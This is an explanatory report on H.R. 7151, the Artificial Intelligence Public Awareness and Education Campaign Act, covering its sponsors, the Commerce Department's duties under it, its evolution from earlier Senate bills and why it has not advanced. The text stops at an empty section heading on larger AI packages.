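# The Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (H.R. 7151)

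## What is the bill, and where does it stand?

The Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (H.R. 7151) is a bill in the United States House of Representatives. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to run a nationwide campaign to teach people where they encounter artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life, what it can and cannot do, and what its benefits and risks are. Representative Nanette Barragán, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, is its one recorded cosponsor. Both represent California districts. The bill is not law. The House sent it to a committee on 20 January 2026, and public records up to June 2026 show no further action.

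H.R. 7151 is a modest bill by the standards of AI legislation, giving duties to the Commerce Department and none to AI companies. The campaign would end five years after enactment, and the bill authorizes no additional funds for it, according to the machine-written summary in *HR7151*, an entry on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50. PRIA, a service that tells households how legislation might affect their finances, reports both points in its entry under the bill's title.

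### What the sponsors announced

Barragán's office made the bill public on 7 January 2026. In the Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Reps. Barragán, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Public Understanding and Trust* (2026), the sponsors listed the information that the Commerce Department would have to provide:

- job opportunities, including federal ones, for people with experience in developing, deploying or using AI
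- the rights that individuals have under existing law with respect to AI
- best practices for telling AI-generated media from other media, including chatbot text and deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen)
- how common AI is in everyday life, in both commercial and personal uses

The item on rights covers "existing" rights, so the campaign would explain current law. The bill would not create any new right against a company or an agency.

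This list is the sponsors' summary, and its emphasis differs from that of the legal text. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025), the text of the matching Senate bill, S. 1699, lists job opportunities last among seven subjects for the campaign's outreach materials, while the House sponsors put them first. The sponsors' list also leaves out a requirement that the Secretary identify groups especially exposed to AI-enabled fraud, such as older people, and warn them about it. Many people would probably notice this duty more than any of the others, and PRIA describes it in the House bill too, along with materials for small businesses. Someone who read only the announcement could miss the fraud prevention and take the bill for a mixture of careers advice and media literacy.

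The announcement's headline pairs public understanding with public trust, but people who learn more about a technology's limits may well trust it less. The bill's official title mentions benefits, risks and prevalence, and the word "trust" does not appear in the Senate text. The people quoted in the announcement also differ in emphasis. Barragán wants consumers "better informed, better protected, and better prepared," while Obernolte hopes Americans will engage with AI "confidently and responsibly." The one endorsement came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington. Hodan Omaar, a policy manager at its Center for Data Innovation, welcomed the bill as a step toward "supporting effective AI adoption." The sponsors also cited survey figures on how little control people feel they have over AI.

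### Why there are two dates

Congress' record of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2026), dates its introduction to 20 January, almost two weeks after the announcement. The announcement reads as though the sponsors introduced the bill on the day they announced it. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Bills of the Week*, a column from a federal technology news outlet, reports that the lawmakers "introduced" the measure earlier in January and "formally filed" it on the 20th.

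H.R. 7151 was formally introduced on 20 January, when the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The announcement of 7 January has no bill number because it came before that step. Members of Congress often say they have "introduced" a bill when they present it to the press, but under House procedure a bill is introduced when a member submits it to the chamber, which then numbers it and sends it to a committee.

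### The sponsors

Both sponsors sit on that committee, as well as its health subcommittee and its communications and technology subcommittee. It is an advantage that their colleagues there know them, but the committee does not have to act on the bill.

Obernolte is the better known of the two on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) describes him as having a graduate degree in AI and decades of experience running a technology company, which made video games. "My first love was always programming artificial intelligence systems," he told the outlet. According to ITIF's biography, *Jay Obernolte*, he also sits on the Budget Committee and chairs a research subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. His Science Committee seat has a small bearing on the campaign, because the Senate text would have the Secretary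 send annual reports to that committee and not to Energy and Commerce.

Obernolte's standing on the subject owes most to the House task force on AI, which he led with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, launched it in February 2024. It had 24 members, half from each party, drawn from 20 committees, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework*. DLA Piper calls both leaders co-chairs, but the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) lists Obernolte as chairman and Lieu as co-chair. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, and Obernolte hoped it would inform Congress and the American people about the advantages, complexities and risks of AI. The campaign bill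 has much the same purpose but did not grow out of the report, because senators had introduced its first version, S. 4596, six months earlier.

Since then Obernolte has gained influence within the party. McCarthy and Hill (2026), in *House Republicans tap Obernolte for policy role*, reported that House Republicans elected Obernolte as their policy chair by voice vote in April 2026, after the only opponent had withdrawn. That year Obernolte also put forward several AI proposals larger than the campaign bill, which appear in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Press Releases*. In April Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to help the country prepare for AI's economic effects. In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad federal framework for AI. In July Obernolte, Trahan and four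 other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full name refers to risk oversight, independent evaluation and reporting.

Barragán has a shorter record on AI but is a senior House Democrat. The Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán's *Committees & Caucuses* dates her appointment to Energy and Commerce to 2019. Since 2024 she has also co-chaired the House Democratic Steering and Policy Committee, which recommends members for committee seats and helps set the party's policy agenda. She has taken an interest in what AI costs ordinary households, and in October 2025 she co-signed a letter by Kevin Mullin, another California Democrat, about the effect of data centers on energy bills. According to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Rep. Mullin Leads Group of Lawmakers Investigating Impact of Data Centers* (2025), the signers wanted utilities and data center developers to be more open so that regulators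 could protect consumers. The campaign bill also reflects a concern for consumers, but otherwise has little in common with the letter.

### What has to happen before it becomes law

A committee referral sends a bill to the group of members who specialize in its subject. The committee can hold a hearing, amend the bill and vote to send it to the full House. It can also do nothing, and most bills in Congress end that way, without being voted down.

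If the committee approved H.R. 7151 and the House passed it, the Senate would have to pass the same text before the President could sign it. The Senate has a companion bill, S. 1699. Companion bills are matching bills introduced in each chamber so that both can consider the same proposal at once. The official U.S. Congress print of S. 1699, dated 8 May 2025, lists four sponsors: Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Kelly. LegiList, in its entry under the bill's title, classes the House and Senate versions as identical. Each chamber still has to vote, however, and the Senate version has to get through its own committee, the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

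Enacting H.R. 7151 would also leave open where the campaign's money comes from, because Congress usually handles spending in two stages. An authorization is a law that sets up a program or permits spending on it, often up to a stated amount. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, usually for a year at a time. For example, Rep. Jay Obernolte's June draft would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI systems, according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Even if Congress enacted the draft, the center would not have that money until Congress appropriated it. H.R. 7151 would require the Secretary to run the campaign but would not authorize any new money for it.

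### The latest recorded status

On 10 June 2026, BillTrack50 still listed the 20 January referral as the last action on H.R. 7151 and showed two sponsors in total. A few weeks earlier, PRIA had listed Obernolte as the only cosponsor, starting on 20 January, so nobody else seems to have joined in the first five months. The Senate bill had not moved either. In June, wtfvote.us listed its May 2025 referral as the latest action.

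The bill may have had a hearing or gained a cosponsor in the second half of 2026 without it appearing in these records. Obernolte's press page is weak evidence that the bill did not advance in those months. Four of the ten releases on the page from 23 March to 2 November 2026 are about AI, but none is about the campaign, and a committee vote would have been an obvious reason to issue one.

H.R. 7151 had not reached the House floor by June, but lack of support for AI education in general does not explain the standstill. On the day it received H.R. 7151, the House passed the AI for Main Street Act by 395 votes to 14, Nextgov/FCW reported. Under that bill, the government's network of small business development centers would help with questions about using AI and training people in it. A modest bill on AI education can evidently win a very large majority once it reaches the floor.

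Sponsors of a stalled bill sometimes fold it into a larger one. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte includes no such campaign in his framework draft, though it would have fit there. The draft's AI literacy provisions work through the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research and education, and serve schools, teachers and colleges. The draft would also raise penalties for criminals who use AI to commit fraud, whereas the campaign would warn their potential victims. The draft would therefore do little to help adults who have left education tell whether a voice on the phone is real.

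A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, so at the start of December 2026 about four weeks remained to enact H.R. 7151 or S. 1699. S. 4596 expired this way at the end of the previous Congress. If either bill expires, its sponsors could introduce the same text again, but it would start over with a new number and a new committee referral.

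## What would the Commerce Department have to do?

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set up the campaign, seven duties to carry out while it ran, and a report to send to Congress each year. The quotations below come from the Senate companion, S. 1699, but the House bill very probably has the same wording. The official U.S. Congress record of H.R. 7151 shows the same long title. LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB7151*, an entry on a bill-tracking service, marks the two bills "Same As," and LegiList labels them "identical." On Congress.gov, identical bills match word for word, while companion measures may be only substantially similar, according to BudgetCounsel's *Glossary of the Congressional Research Service*, a copy of the site's definitions.

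Machine-written summaries of the House bill match the Senate text on nearly everything. PRIA lists the same 180-day period, small-business partners and end after five years, and BillTrack50 lists the same performance indicators and outreach to older people. One of the small discrepancies is that PRIA says the campaign would highlight "college-level training options," while the Senate text refers to jobs at colleges and universities. This looks more like an error in the summary than a difference between the bills.

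### Definitions

Subsection (a) defines six terms. The most important is "AI consumer literacy," because improving it is one of the campaign's two purposes. It means understanding what different kinds of AI can and cannot do, and being able to use the information that comes with AI products to make responsible decisions about "exposure to and the acquisition and use of" them. The word "exposure" widens the audience beyond customers. For example, the campaign could explain what résumé-screening software does to job applicants who are screened by it but didn't buy it.

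The bill uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A bank's fraud filter and a map app's route planner qualify. The definition is older than ChatGPT and does not mention generated text or images, but the bill's list of subjects for the campaign does.

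### Setting up the campaign

Under subsection (b), the Secretary must establish the campaign within 180 days of enactment, in coordination with the heads of "relevant Federal agencies." The bill names two of these agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on standards and measurement, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which works on telecommunications and internet policy. Both are part of the Commerce Department.

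Under the subsection, the campaign's purposes are to provide information about how prevalent AI is in daily life and to improve AI consumer literacy. Subsection (c) lists seven duties the Secretary must carry out for these purposes.

### The seven duties

*Measuring results.* The Secretary must choose key performance indicators, collect any baseline data needed for comparison, and use the results to evaluate the campaign. The indicators must cover audience reach, engagement, adoption of best practices, and satisfaction with the materials. Only adoption of best practices concerns what people do after seeing the materials. To measure it, the department might ask a sample of adults before the launch what they would do if a relative phoned with an urgent request for money, and again a year later.

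The Secretary would have to make it easier for people to find and share information about their legal rights relating to AI. One obvious way is to publish a plain-language guide. It could explain the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which, according to the legislative news service Legis1, sets out procedures for removing intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. It could also tell people who are denied loans that federal credit law entitles them to the reasons, whether or not software made the decision.

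The phrase "under law" isn't limited to federal law, so the guide could also cover state rules. That would make it more useful but harder to keep accurate. In May 2025, when senators introduced S. 1699, House Republicans were trying to block enforcement of state AI regulations, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology.

*Checking where media came from.* The Secretary must promote best practices for detecting provenance information, which is evidence of where digital media came from and how it was made or altered. The department must also provide guidance on available tools. A web page might show readers how to look for an embedded record of the camera or program that produced a photograph, and explain that a missing record does not mean the photograph is fake. For chatbot text, it might advise readers to check the claims against another source instead of guessing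 from the style who or what wrote it.

The announcement from the Office of Rep. Nanette Barragán presents deepfakes and chatbot content as required subjects. The Senate text requires guidance on media that algorithms have generated or significantly modified, but says only that this "may include" deepfakes and chatbot content. The department could therefore leave deepfakes out, though that seems unlikely.

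The fraud warnings are also one of the ways the Secretary must carry out this duty. They are an odd fit, since someone who hears a cloned voice on a landline has no file to inspect. But the clause is broad. The Secretary must identify groups "particularly susceptible" to AI-enabled fraud, including senior citizens, and conduct outreach to inform and "inoculate" them. A radio spot might describe a caller who sounds like a grandchild in trouble and advise listeners to hang up and dial the grandchild's usual number.

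Other organizations already do some of this work. AARP, a membership organization for older Americans, runs a free Fraud Watch Network with a telephone helpline. Its BankSafe program teaches employees of banks, credit unions and shops to spot financial exploitation before any money moves. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit aging-services providers, covered a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing on deepfakes, chatbots and fraud against older people, held on 29 July 2026. Commerce could reach an existing audience by working through groups like AARP and LeadingAge.

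*Producing materials for the general public.* The bill describes this duty in the most detail, listing seven subjects that the outreach materials must include. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Subject in S. 1699 | What the department might produce |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI performs, such as classification, product recommendation, translation and generating text, images, video or speech | A short video on how a shopping site chooses what to recommend |
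| Applications that make individuals more productive, such as text-to-speech, route planning and predictive text | A leaflet on AI features already in most phones |
| Commercial applications, such as automated decision-making, fraud detection and financial trading | An explanation of why a bank's software might block a card payment |
| Capabilities and limitations of consumer products, with questions to ask a provider and legal considerations | A checklist for someone buying an AI tutoring service |
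| Uses in particular fields, including personal finance, health care recommendations, creative work and business management | A page on what to check before acting on a chatbot's financial advice |
| Widely accepted best practices for protecting personal data | Advice on what not to type into a chatbot |
| Job opportunities, including in the federal government and higher education | A guide to finding AI vacancies at federal agencies and universities |

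The checklist would probably be the most practical of these for a shopper. A parent considering the tutoring service might ask how often it gives wrong answers, whether the company keeps a child's conversations, and how to reach a person when something goes wrong. The questions help even if the company answers badly, because a vague answer is a reason to look elsewhere.

The clause on jobs concerns opportunities for "technologists and others with experience" in developing, deploying or using AI. That is a narrower audience than the sponsors' announcement suggests. The announcement cites a figure that one in five US workers use AI in some part of their job, and adds that many receive little guidance or training. The clause would not provide that training. An office worker whose employer has just introduced a chatbot would get more from the material on business uses.

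*Helping small businesses.* The Secretary must consult the head of the Small Business Administration on the parts of the campaign relevant to small business owners. These might include a guide to choosing AI bookkeeping software, or a warning about callers who pose as suppliers and ask for payment to a new account.

The Secretary would have to consider the needs of regions, economies and groups that may encounter AI in different ways. A farming county might need different examples from a city full of office workers. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider these needs, so the department could still run much the same campaign everywhere.

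The Secretary would have to coordinate and promote the campaign at the state and local levels, including by partnering with governments, nonprofits and private companies. For example, a state attorney general's office could add its own complaint line to a federal leaflet on scams, or a public library could use the campaign's materials in a class.

### Getting the material to people

Subsection (e) requires the Secretary to publish all the materials on a website or page that works on a phone, and to make them available in a variety of languages. The Secretary must also distribute the core messages through several channels, including television, radio, internet platforms and advertisements on them. The bill authorizes no new money for the advertising.

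The bill explicitly allows machine translation for the language versions, and machine translation is also one of the AI tasks the materials must describe. The bill does not require a human translator to check the translations, and an error in a page about legal rights could mislead the people who most need the information.

Small-business material would go out through the SBA's partners, so an owner could hear about the campaign from a local adviser. These partners include SCORE, originally the Service Corps of Retired Executives, and small business development centers, which would also offer AI help under the AI for Main Street Act.

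Under subsection (d), the Secretary must update the materials and the performance indicators every year "as needed." Reasons for an update include new products, new consumer concerns and disappointing results. This is sensible because advice about AI goes out of date quickly. Counting fingers to spot fake images, for example, was more useful in 2023 than it is now. But the bill doesn't require a faster correction when a new kind of scam appears between annual updates.

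### Who has a say

While running the campaign, the Secretary must consult researchers, private industry, community development organizations, nonprofits, and state, local, Tribal and territorial governments. Industry here includes both companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it. The Secretary must also consult the heads of six federal bodies:

- the Consumer Product Safety Commission
- the Department of Education
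- NIST
- the National Science Foundation
- NTIA
- the SBA

This list omits the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is surprising in a bill about consumer literacy and scams because the FTC enforces federal consumer protection law and collects fraud complaints. Congress Docket's *A bill to prevent fraud enabled by artificial intelligence* describes a separate proposal that would give the FTC much of the same work. The commission would post searchable information on AI-enabled scams on its web portal and work with the media and law enforcement to get that information to older people and their caregivers.

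The Secretary could still involve the FTC. The bill uses the broad definition of "Federal agency" from federal administrative law, which includes independent commissions, so the FTC could count as a "relevant" agency under subsection (b). Subsection (f) also requires the Secretary to consult any other official the Secretary identifies as having relevant expertise. But both routes depend on the Secretary's judgment, so leaving the FTC out would not clearly break the law.

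Companies would advise on the campaign, could join partnerships to promote it, and might help distribute it. Their knowledge would be useful because developers often know a product's weaknesses before anyone else, but they also have a reason to play those weaknesses down. S. 1699 has no conflict-of-interest rule for the companies involved, so the Secretary would have to write one or rely on the academics and nonprofits involved to object.

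### What the Secretary could choose

Most of the bill uses the word "shall," which makes a duty mandatory. The Secretary must run the campaign, measure it, update it, consult on it and report on it. The clearest exception is subsection (e), under which the Secretary "may" select one or more private or nonprofit organizations with experience of public service campaigns to help with distribution. Commerce could also handle distribution itself.

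Even the mandatory parts give the Secretary considerable discretion. The bill sets no minimum number of languages, advertisements or people reached, and no targets for the performance indicators. The Secretary also decides which languages are appropriate. A large campaign with local events in every state would comply, but a small one with a decent website, a few broadcast spots and a yearly survey might also meet the letter of nearly every clause.

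### The title promises more than the main clause

The long title of S. 1699 describes a campaign to provide information about the benefits of AI, its risks and its prevalence in daily life. But subsection (b), which creates the campaign, mentions only prevalence and AI consumer literacy. The words "benefits" and "risks" appear only in the long title.

Most descriptions of the bill follow its title. The sponsors' announcement describes a campaign "focused on the benefits, risks, and increasing prevalence" of AI, and Nextgov/FCW also describes one about risks and benefits. BillTrack50's summary says the campaign would distribute information on "the benefits and risks of AI products," while the Senate text refers to their capabilities and limitations. The difference could matter if a future Secretary wanted to emphasize one side. Courts may consider a statute's title when its wording is unclear,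 but the provisions set the duties.

Those provisions do address risks. The materials must cover the limitations of AI products, legal considerations in using them and ways to protect personal data. The fraud clause is entirely about a risk. Yearly updates must respond to "new consumer concerns," which could include almost any harm that people start to worry about. The material on applications that raise productivity covers benefits.

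So the campaign could not be pure promotion, but it could be quite selective, because the risks the bill specifies are mainly those people face as customers or targets of fraud. The Secretary could discuss job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots or the dangers of very capable AI systems, but no clause clearly requires it. A campaign that explained what AI products do, acknowledged that they make mistakes and warned about scams would probably satisfy subsection (b) without covering those subjects.

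The drafters could close the gap by adding "benefits and risks" to subsection (b). They might prefer not to, because officials, companies and critics would then have to agree on the main risks, which is harder than agreeing on "limitations."

### What the bill leaves alone

S. 1699 imposes no duties or penalties on companies. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classed the 2024 version as applying mainly to government, and the same is true of this one. Developers would not have to label AI-generated media, test their products or publish anything about them. Sellers would not have to answer the questions on the checklist. This limits the literacy that the campaign could achieve, because the bill defines literacy partly as the ability to use information provided about AI products but does not require anyone to provide it.

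The AI Fraud Accountability Act, H.R. 7786, would address some of the same scams by punishing the callers, if authorities could find them, rather than by teaching potential victims to be suspicious, as the campaign bill would. Representatives Vern Buchanan, a Republican, and Darren Soto, a Democrat, both of Florida, announced it in *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear That If You Use AI*, published by Buchanan's office. The bill would create criminal penalties of up to three years in prison, along with FTC enforcement, for people who commit fraud with highly realistic AI-generated impersonations, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 7786*.

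The bill creates no new rights, so someone who learned from the guide that a company had broken an existing law would have to use the remedies that law already provides. The bill sets up no complaints office and gives nobody a right to compensation. It also creates no new agency, which is consistent with the White House's AI policy framework of March 2026. Legis1 reports that the administration used the framework to urge Congress to rely on existing agencies and to strengthen efforts against AI-enabled scams on vulnerable people.

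### A worked timetable

If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, a few days before the current Congress ends, and the Secretary used the full 180 days allowed, the campaign would start on 29 June 2027.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The bill becomes law |
| 29 June 2027 | The campaign must exist, and in this example starts |
| 29 June 2028 | The first report to Congress is due |
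| 29 June 2029, 2030 and 2031 | Further reports are due |
| 31 December 2031 | The campaign ends |

The campaign would last about four and a half years, because the five years run from enactment, not from the launch. If the launch slipped to 29 June 2028, the campaign would last three and a half years, and Congress would receive three reports instead of four. The bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

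Six months is a short time to prepare. The baseline data should come from people who have not yet seen the campaign, so the department would want to collect most of it before June 2027. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency planning a new public survey normally has to invite comments for 60 days, and then for another 30 while the White House budget office reviews the plan. The department would have to write the questions before the first comment period and run the survey after the review. It could save time by using existing survey data, if it found any that matched its indicators.

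The first report is due within a year after the Secretary "initiates" the campaign, whereas the 180-day deadline is for "establishing" it. The bill defines neither word. If the department announced a campaign in June 2027 but distributed nothing until the autumn, the Secretary could argue that the first report was not due until autumn 2028.

Each report must give the indicators and their measured values, summarize the campaign's materials, and recommend what to do next, including where results have fallen short. The reports go to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. The Secretary does not have to publish them, but the committees could.

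On this timetable, the last required report would arrive in June 2031, six months before the campaign ended. The next would be due in June 2032, but the reporting requirement ends with the campaign. If Congress wanted a final evaluation of the whole campaign, it would have to request one.

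## How has the bill changed since 2024, and why has it not passed?

The campaign has come before Congress in three bills: S. 4596 in June 2024, S. 1699 in May 2025 and the House bill in January 2026. Only S. 4596 got out of committee. The text roughly doubled in length between 2024 and 2025, and most of the additions came from a separate proposal, the Consumers LEARN AI Act.

### The 2024 bill

Senator Todd Young of Indiana introduced S. 4596 on 20 June 2024 with one cosponsor, Brian Schatz of Hawaii. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July, along with nine other AI bills. All ten had bipartisan support, according to the law firm Mintz's summary of the session, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024).

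After a Senate committee approves a bill, it must still report it, or formally send it to the full Senate. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, reported S. 4596 on 18 December 2024, 140 days after the committee vote, according to GovInfo, the federal government's document site. The bill went onto the Senate calendar, the list of measures ready for debate. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired when the Congress ended 16 days later, on 3 January 2025.

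In July the committee ordered the bill reported "without amendment," but in December Cantwell reported it "with an amendment." The amendment only added a closing parenthesis that the drafters had left off after a reference to the Higher Education Act, so it was not a concession to someone who objected to the bill. The June and December prints from the U.S. Congress are otherwise identical, including the misspelling "activitiy" in the clause on fraud.

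The amendment is therefore not a sign of a dispute. Cantwell did not file the written report that committees usually use to explain a bill, so there is no official account of the delay either.

### Where the new provisions came from

On 30 July 2024, the day before the committee approved S. 4596, Senators Mark Kelly and Mike Rounds introduced the Consumer Literacy and Empowerment to Advance Responsible Navigation of Artificial Intelligence Act, or Consumers LEARN AI Act. U.S. Congress' *Consumers LEARN AI Act* (2024) would have had the Secretary of Commerce write a national strategy for AI consumer literacy and then run a campaign based on it.

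The table compares the two versions of the campaign bill. The last column gives the closest match in the Kelly and Rounds bill.

| Provision | S. 4596 (2024) | S. 1699 (2025) | Consumers LEARN AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consumer literacy | No mention | A definition, and one of the campaign's two purposes | Nearly the same definition |
| Performance indicators | Left to the Secretary | Four required | Similar examples, with a different test of success |
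| Updates to materials | None | Every year, as needed | Every year, as needed |
| Reports to Congress | One | One a year | One a year |
| Distribution | No rules | Website, television, radio, internet, several languages | Much the same |
| Small businesses | No mention | Work with the Small Business Administration | Much the same |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment | None |
| New money | None | None | Whatever sums are necessary, 2025 to 2034 |

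The wording leaves little doubt about where the additions came from. S. 1699 repeats the definition of AI consumer literacy almost exactly, but shortens "safe and responsible decisions" to "responsible decisions." It also lists the same AI tasks in the same order, from classification to generating speech.

The bills' supporters also overlap. Kelly and Rounds both joined S. 1699 as sponsors. *Kelly, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, names six endorsers of S. 1699, including AARP and the web-hosting company GoDaddy. All six had backed the Consumers LEARN AI Act, according to his office's *Kelly, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Enhance Consumer Literacy and Confidence*. Rounds also reused a sentence calling consumer literacy "a critical piece" of keeping the United States ahead on AI. The merger is a fairly safe inference,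 but the 2025 announcement does not mention it.

The five-year limit is the exception, since neither 2024 bill had an end date. The sponsors may have thought a temporary program would be easier to pass, but they gave no reason for the limit in their announcement.

The Consumers LEARN AI Act also had a House version, sponsored by Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, and Marc Molinaro, a New York Republican. In *Legislation Introduced to Enhance Consumer AI Literacy*, a report by the Delaware radio station WGMD, Molinaro stressed help for small businesses and advice on protecting personal data, both of which are in S. 1699. By 2025, Blunt Rochester had moved to the Senate and Molinaro had lost re-election, so any House companion to S. 1699 needed new sponsors. That may be part of why the companion took another eight months to appear.

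### What the merger left out

Most of the new duties in S. 1699 come from a bill with open-ended funding, but its funding clause comes from S. 4596, which authorized no money. The department would have to produce more material, distribute it more widely and report on it more often, with no more money than in the 2024 version. The lack of funding probably makes the bill easier to vote for, but also harder for the department to carry out.

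The sponsors also dropped two outside checks. The Consumers LEARN AI Act would have given the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, 90 days to list the government's existing AI literacy programs for consumers and assess how well they worked. The national strategy would have been based partly on that review. The Secretary would also have had to hire a private or nonprofit organization to evaluate the campaign. S. 1699 requires neither, so Commerce could unknowingly duplicate an existing program and would evaluate the campaign itself.

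S. 1699 clearly improved how the campaign's success would be measured. The Consumers LEARN AI Act suggested judging the campaign partly by how many consumers adopted AI products and how satisfied they were with them, so a retiree who learned enough to turn down a useless AI investment service would count against the campaign. S. 1699 replaced these measures with whether people adopt best practices and are satisfied with the campaign's materials.

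The current bill's title is broader than its main clause because the 2025 drafters narrowed the clause but kept the title. In S. 4596, both covered AI's benefits, risks and prevalence. The drafters also made guidance on deepfakes and chatbot content optional, whereas S. 4596 had required it.

The Federal Trade Commission's absence has a similar history. The Consumers LEARN AI Act listed seven other officials the Secretary could consult, including the commission's chair, the attorney general, and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. S. 1699 omits all seven, perhaps because the drafters wanted a shorter bill.

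### Why the 2024 version ran out of time

The best-documented reason the bill has not passed is timing. The committee acted just before the Senate's August recess in an election year, and Mintz judged at the time that little time remained and that none of the ten bills was likely to pass. The committee then took four and a half months to report S. 4596.

Small bills that run out of time can sometimes pass as part of a larger bill that Congress cannot easily reject, such as the annual defense bill. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, suggested doing this with AI bills at the end of 2024. Sokler (2024), in *Senator Rounds (R-SD) Unveils Five AI Bills for Congress to Consider*, called it perhaps the "most viable path" but an increasingly narrow one. S. 4596 did not pass this way.

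Other AI education bills also failed to pass, so the failure of S. 4596 is weak evidence about its merits. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills (Axios, 2024). They included the LIFT AI Act, on AI literacy in schools, and the NSF AI Education Act, on training programs at the National Science Foundation. Both were before the same committee again in 2026.

### Why the current versions have not moved

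S. 1699 has done worse than its predecessor, although it had more sponsors and better drafting. Young introduced it only four months into a two-year Congress, so lack of time cannot explain why it spent its first year in committee without action.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, now chairs the committee. In summer 2026 he was considering a session on AI bills for 29 July but had not officially scheduled it, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Cruz told Politico that the session was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law" and that the choice of bills would depend on bipartisan agreement. The IAPP thought he would probably wait for the administration's approval before bringing the package to the committee.

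On paper, S. 1699 meets Cruz's test fairly well, since it has two sponsors from each party and the committee had already approved a simpler version. But a chair who holds AI bills back for a package can delay the uncontroversial ones along with the rest. This could plausibly explain the delay in the summer of 2026, though Cruz did not mention S. 1699 in the remarks the IAPP quoted.

The House committee handling the bill has been working on other subjects. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills* (2026) does not include H.R. 7151 on the agenda for a voting session on 20 July. Most of the 29 bills concern energy, illegal drugs or health care, and the only one with AI in its title deals with the effect of data centers on families' energy costs. The committee advanced 29 bills over two days, according to *House Energy and Commerce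 Committee Holds Markup, Advances 29 Bills* (2026), a summary from AACOM, an association of osteopathic medical colleges.

Barragán's party is a weak explanation for the bill's lack of progress. Republicans hold the majority, and the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, is a Republican. But nine of the 29 bills on the July agenda list a Democrat as the first or only sponsor, and H.R. 7151 has a Republican cosponsor who sits on the committee.

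Competition for attention is a more convincing explanation, since Congress can easily postpone a public information campaign even if it is easy to support. By September 2026 members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Some addressed more dramatic questions than consumer education. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a separate AI safety bill, but that neither their proposals nor Kennedy's had a timetable for a vote.

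The midterm elections made this worse. As the Senate entered its last week before them, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass by then was about electricity costs.

### The eleven bills that cleared committee

Committee approval would not have guaranteed a vote in the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), an article in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, reported on 17 September 2026 that none of the eleven AI bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor.

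The campaign bill was almost certainly not one of the eleven. Ten of them are probably the bills that the House Science Committee approved on 25 June, and H.R. 7151 is not on the committee's list of those bills and their votes. The eleventh is less certain, but Saxena's summary mentions a measure that would require audits, incident reports and transparency from developers of advanced AI, which matches the FRONTIER Act and not the campaign bill.

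The Science Committee's list includes several bills with similar aims to the campaign:

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT AI Act | Support AI literacy in schools | 34–1 |
| NSF AI Education Act | Expand AI education and workforce training | 33–0 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Develop standards for detecting AI-generated media and showing where media came from | 35–0 |

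These votes suggest that the campaign bill's main problem is getting onto a committee's agenda. The bill is before the Energy and Commerce Committee, but the Science Committee set aside a day for AI. Obernolte, who sits on both committees, offered several amendments at the June session. If the sponsors rewrote the bill so that the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the campaign, the House might refer it to the Science Committee, which already handles much of that agency's work.

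Changing committees would solve only part of the problem, because even bills with unanimous committee votes were still waiting for a House vote in mid-September. Zoe Lofgren of California, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take up the ten bills before the end of the Congress, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026). She also complained that Republicans had kept some Democratic proposals from consideration. The House can move faster when its leaders want to, as it did with the AI for Main Street Act in January.

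### The larger AI packages

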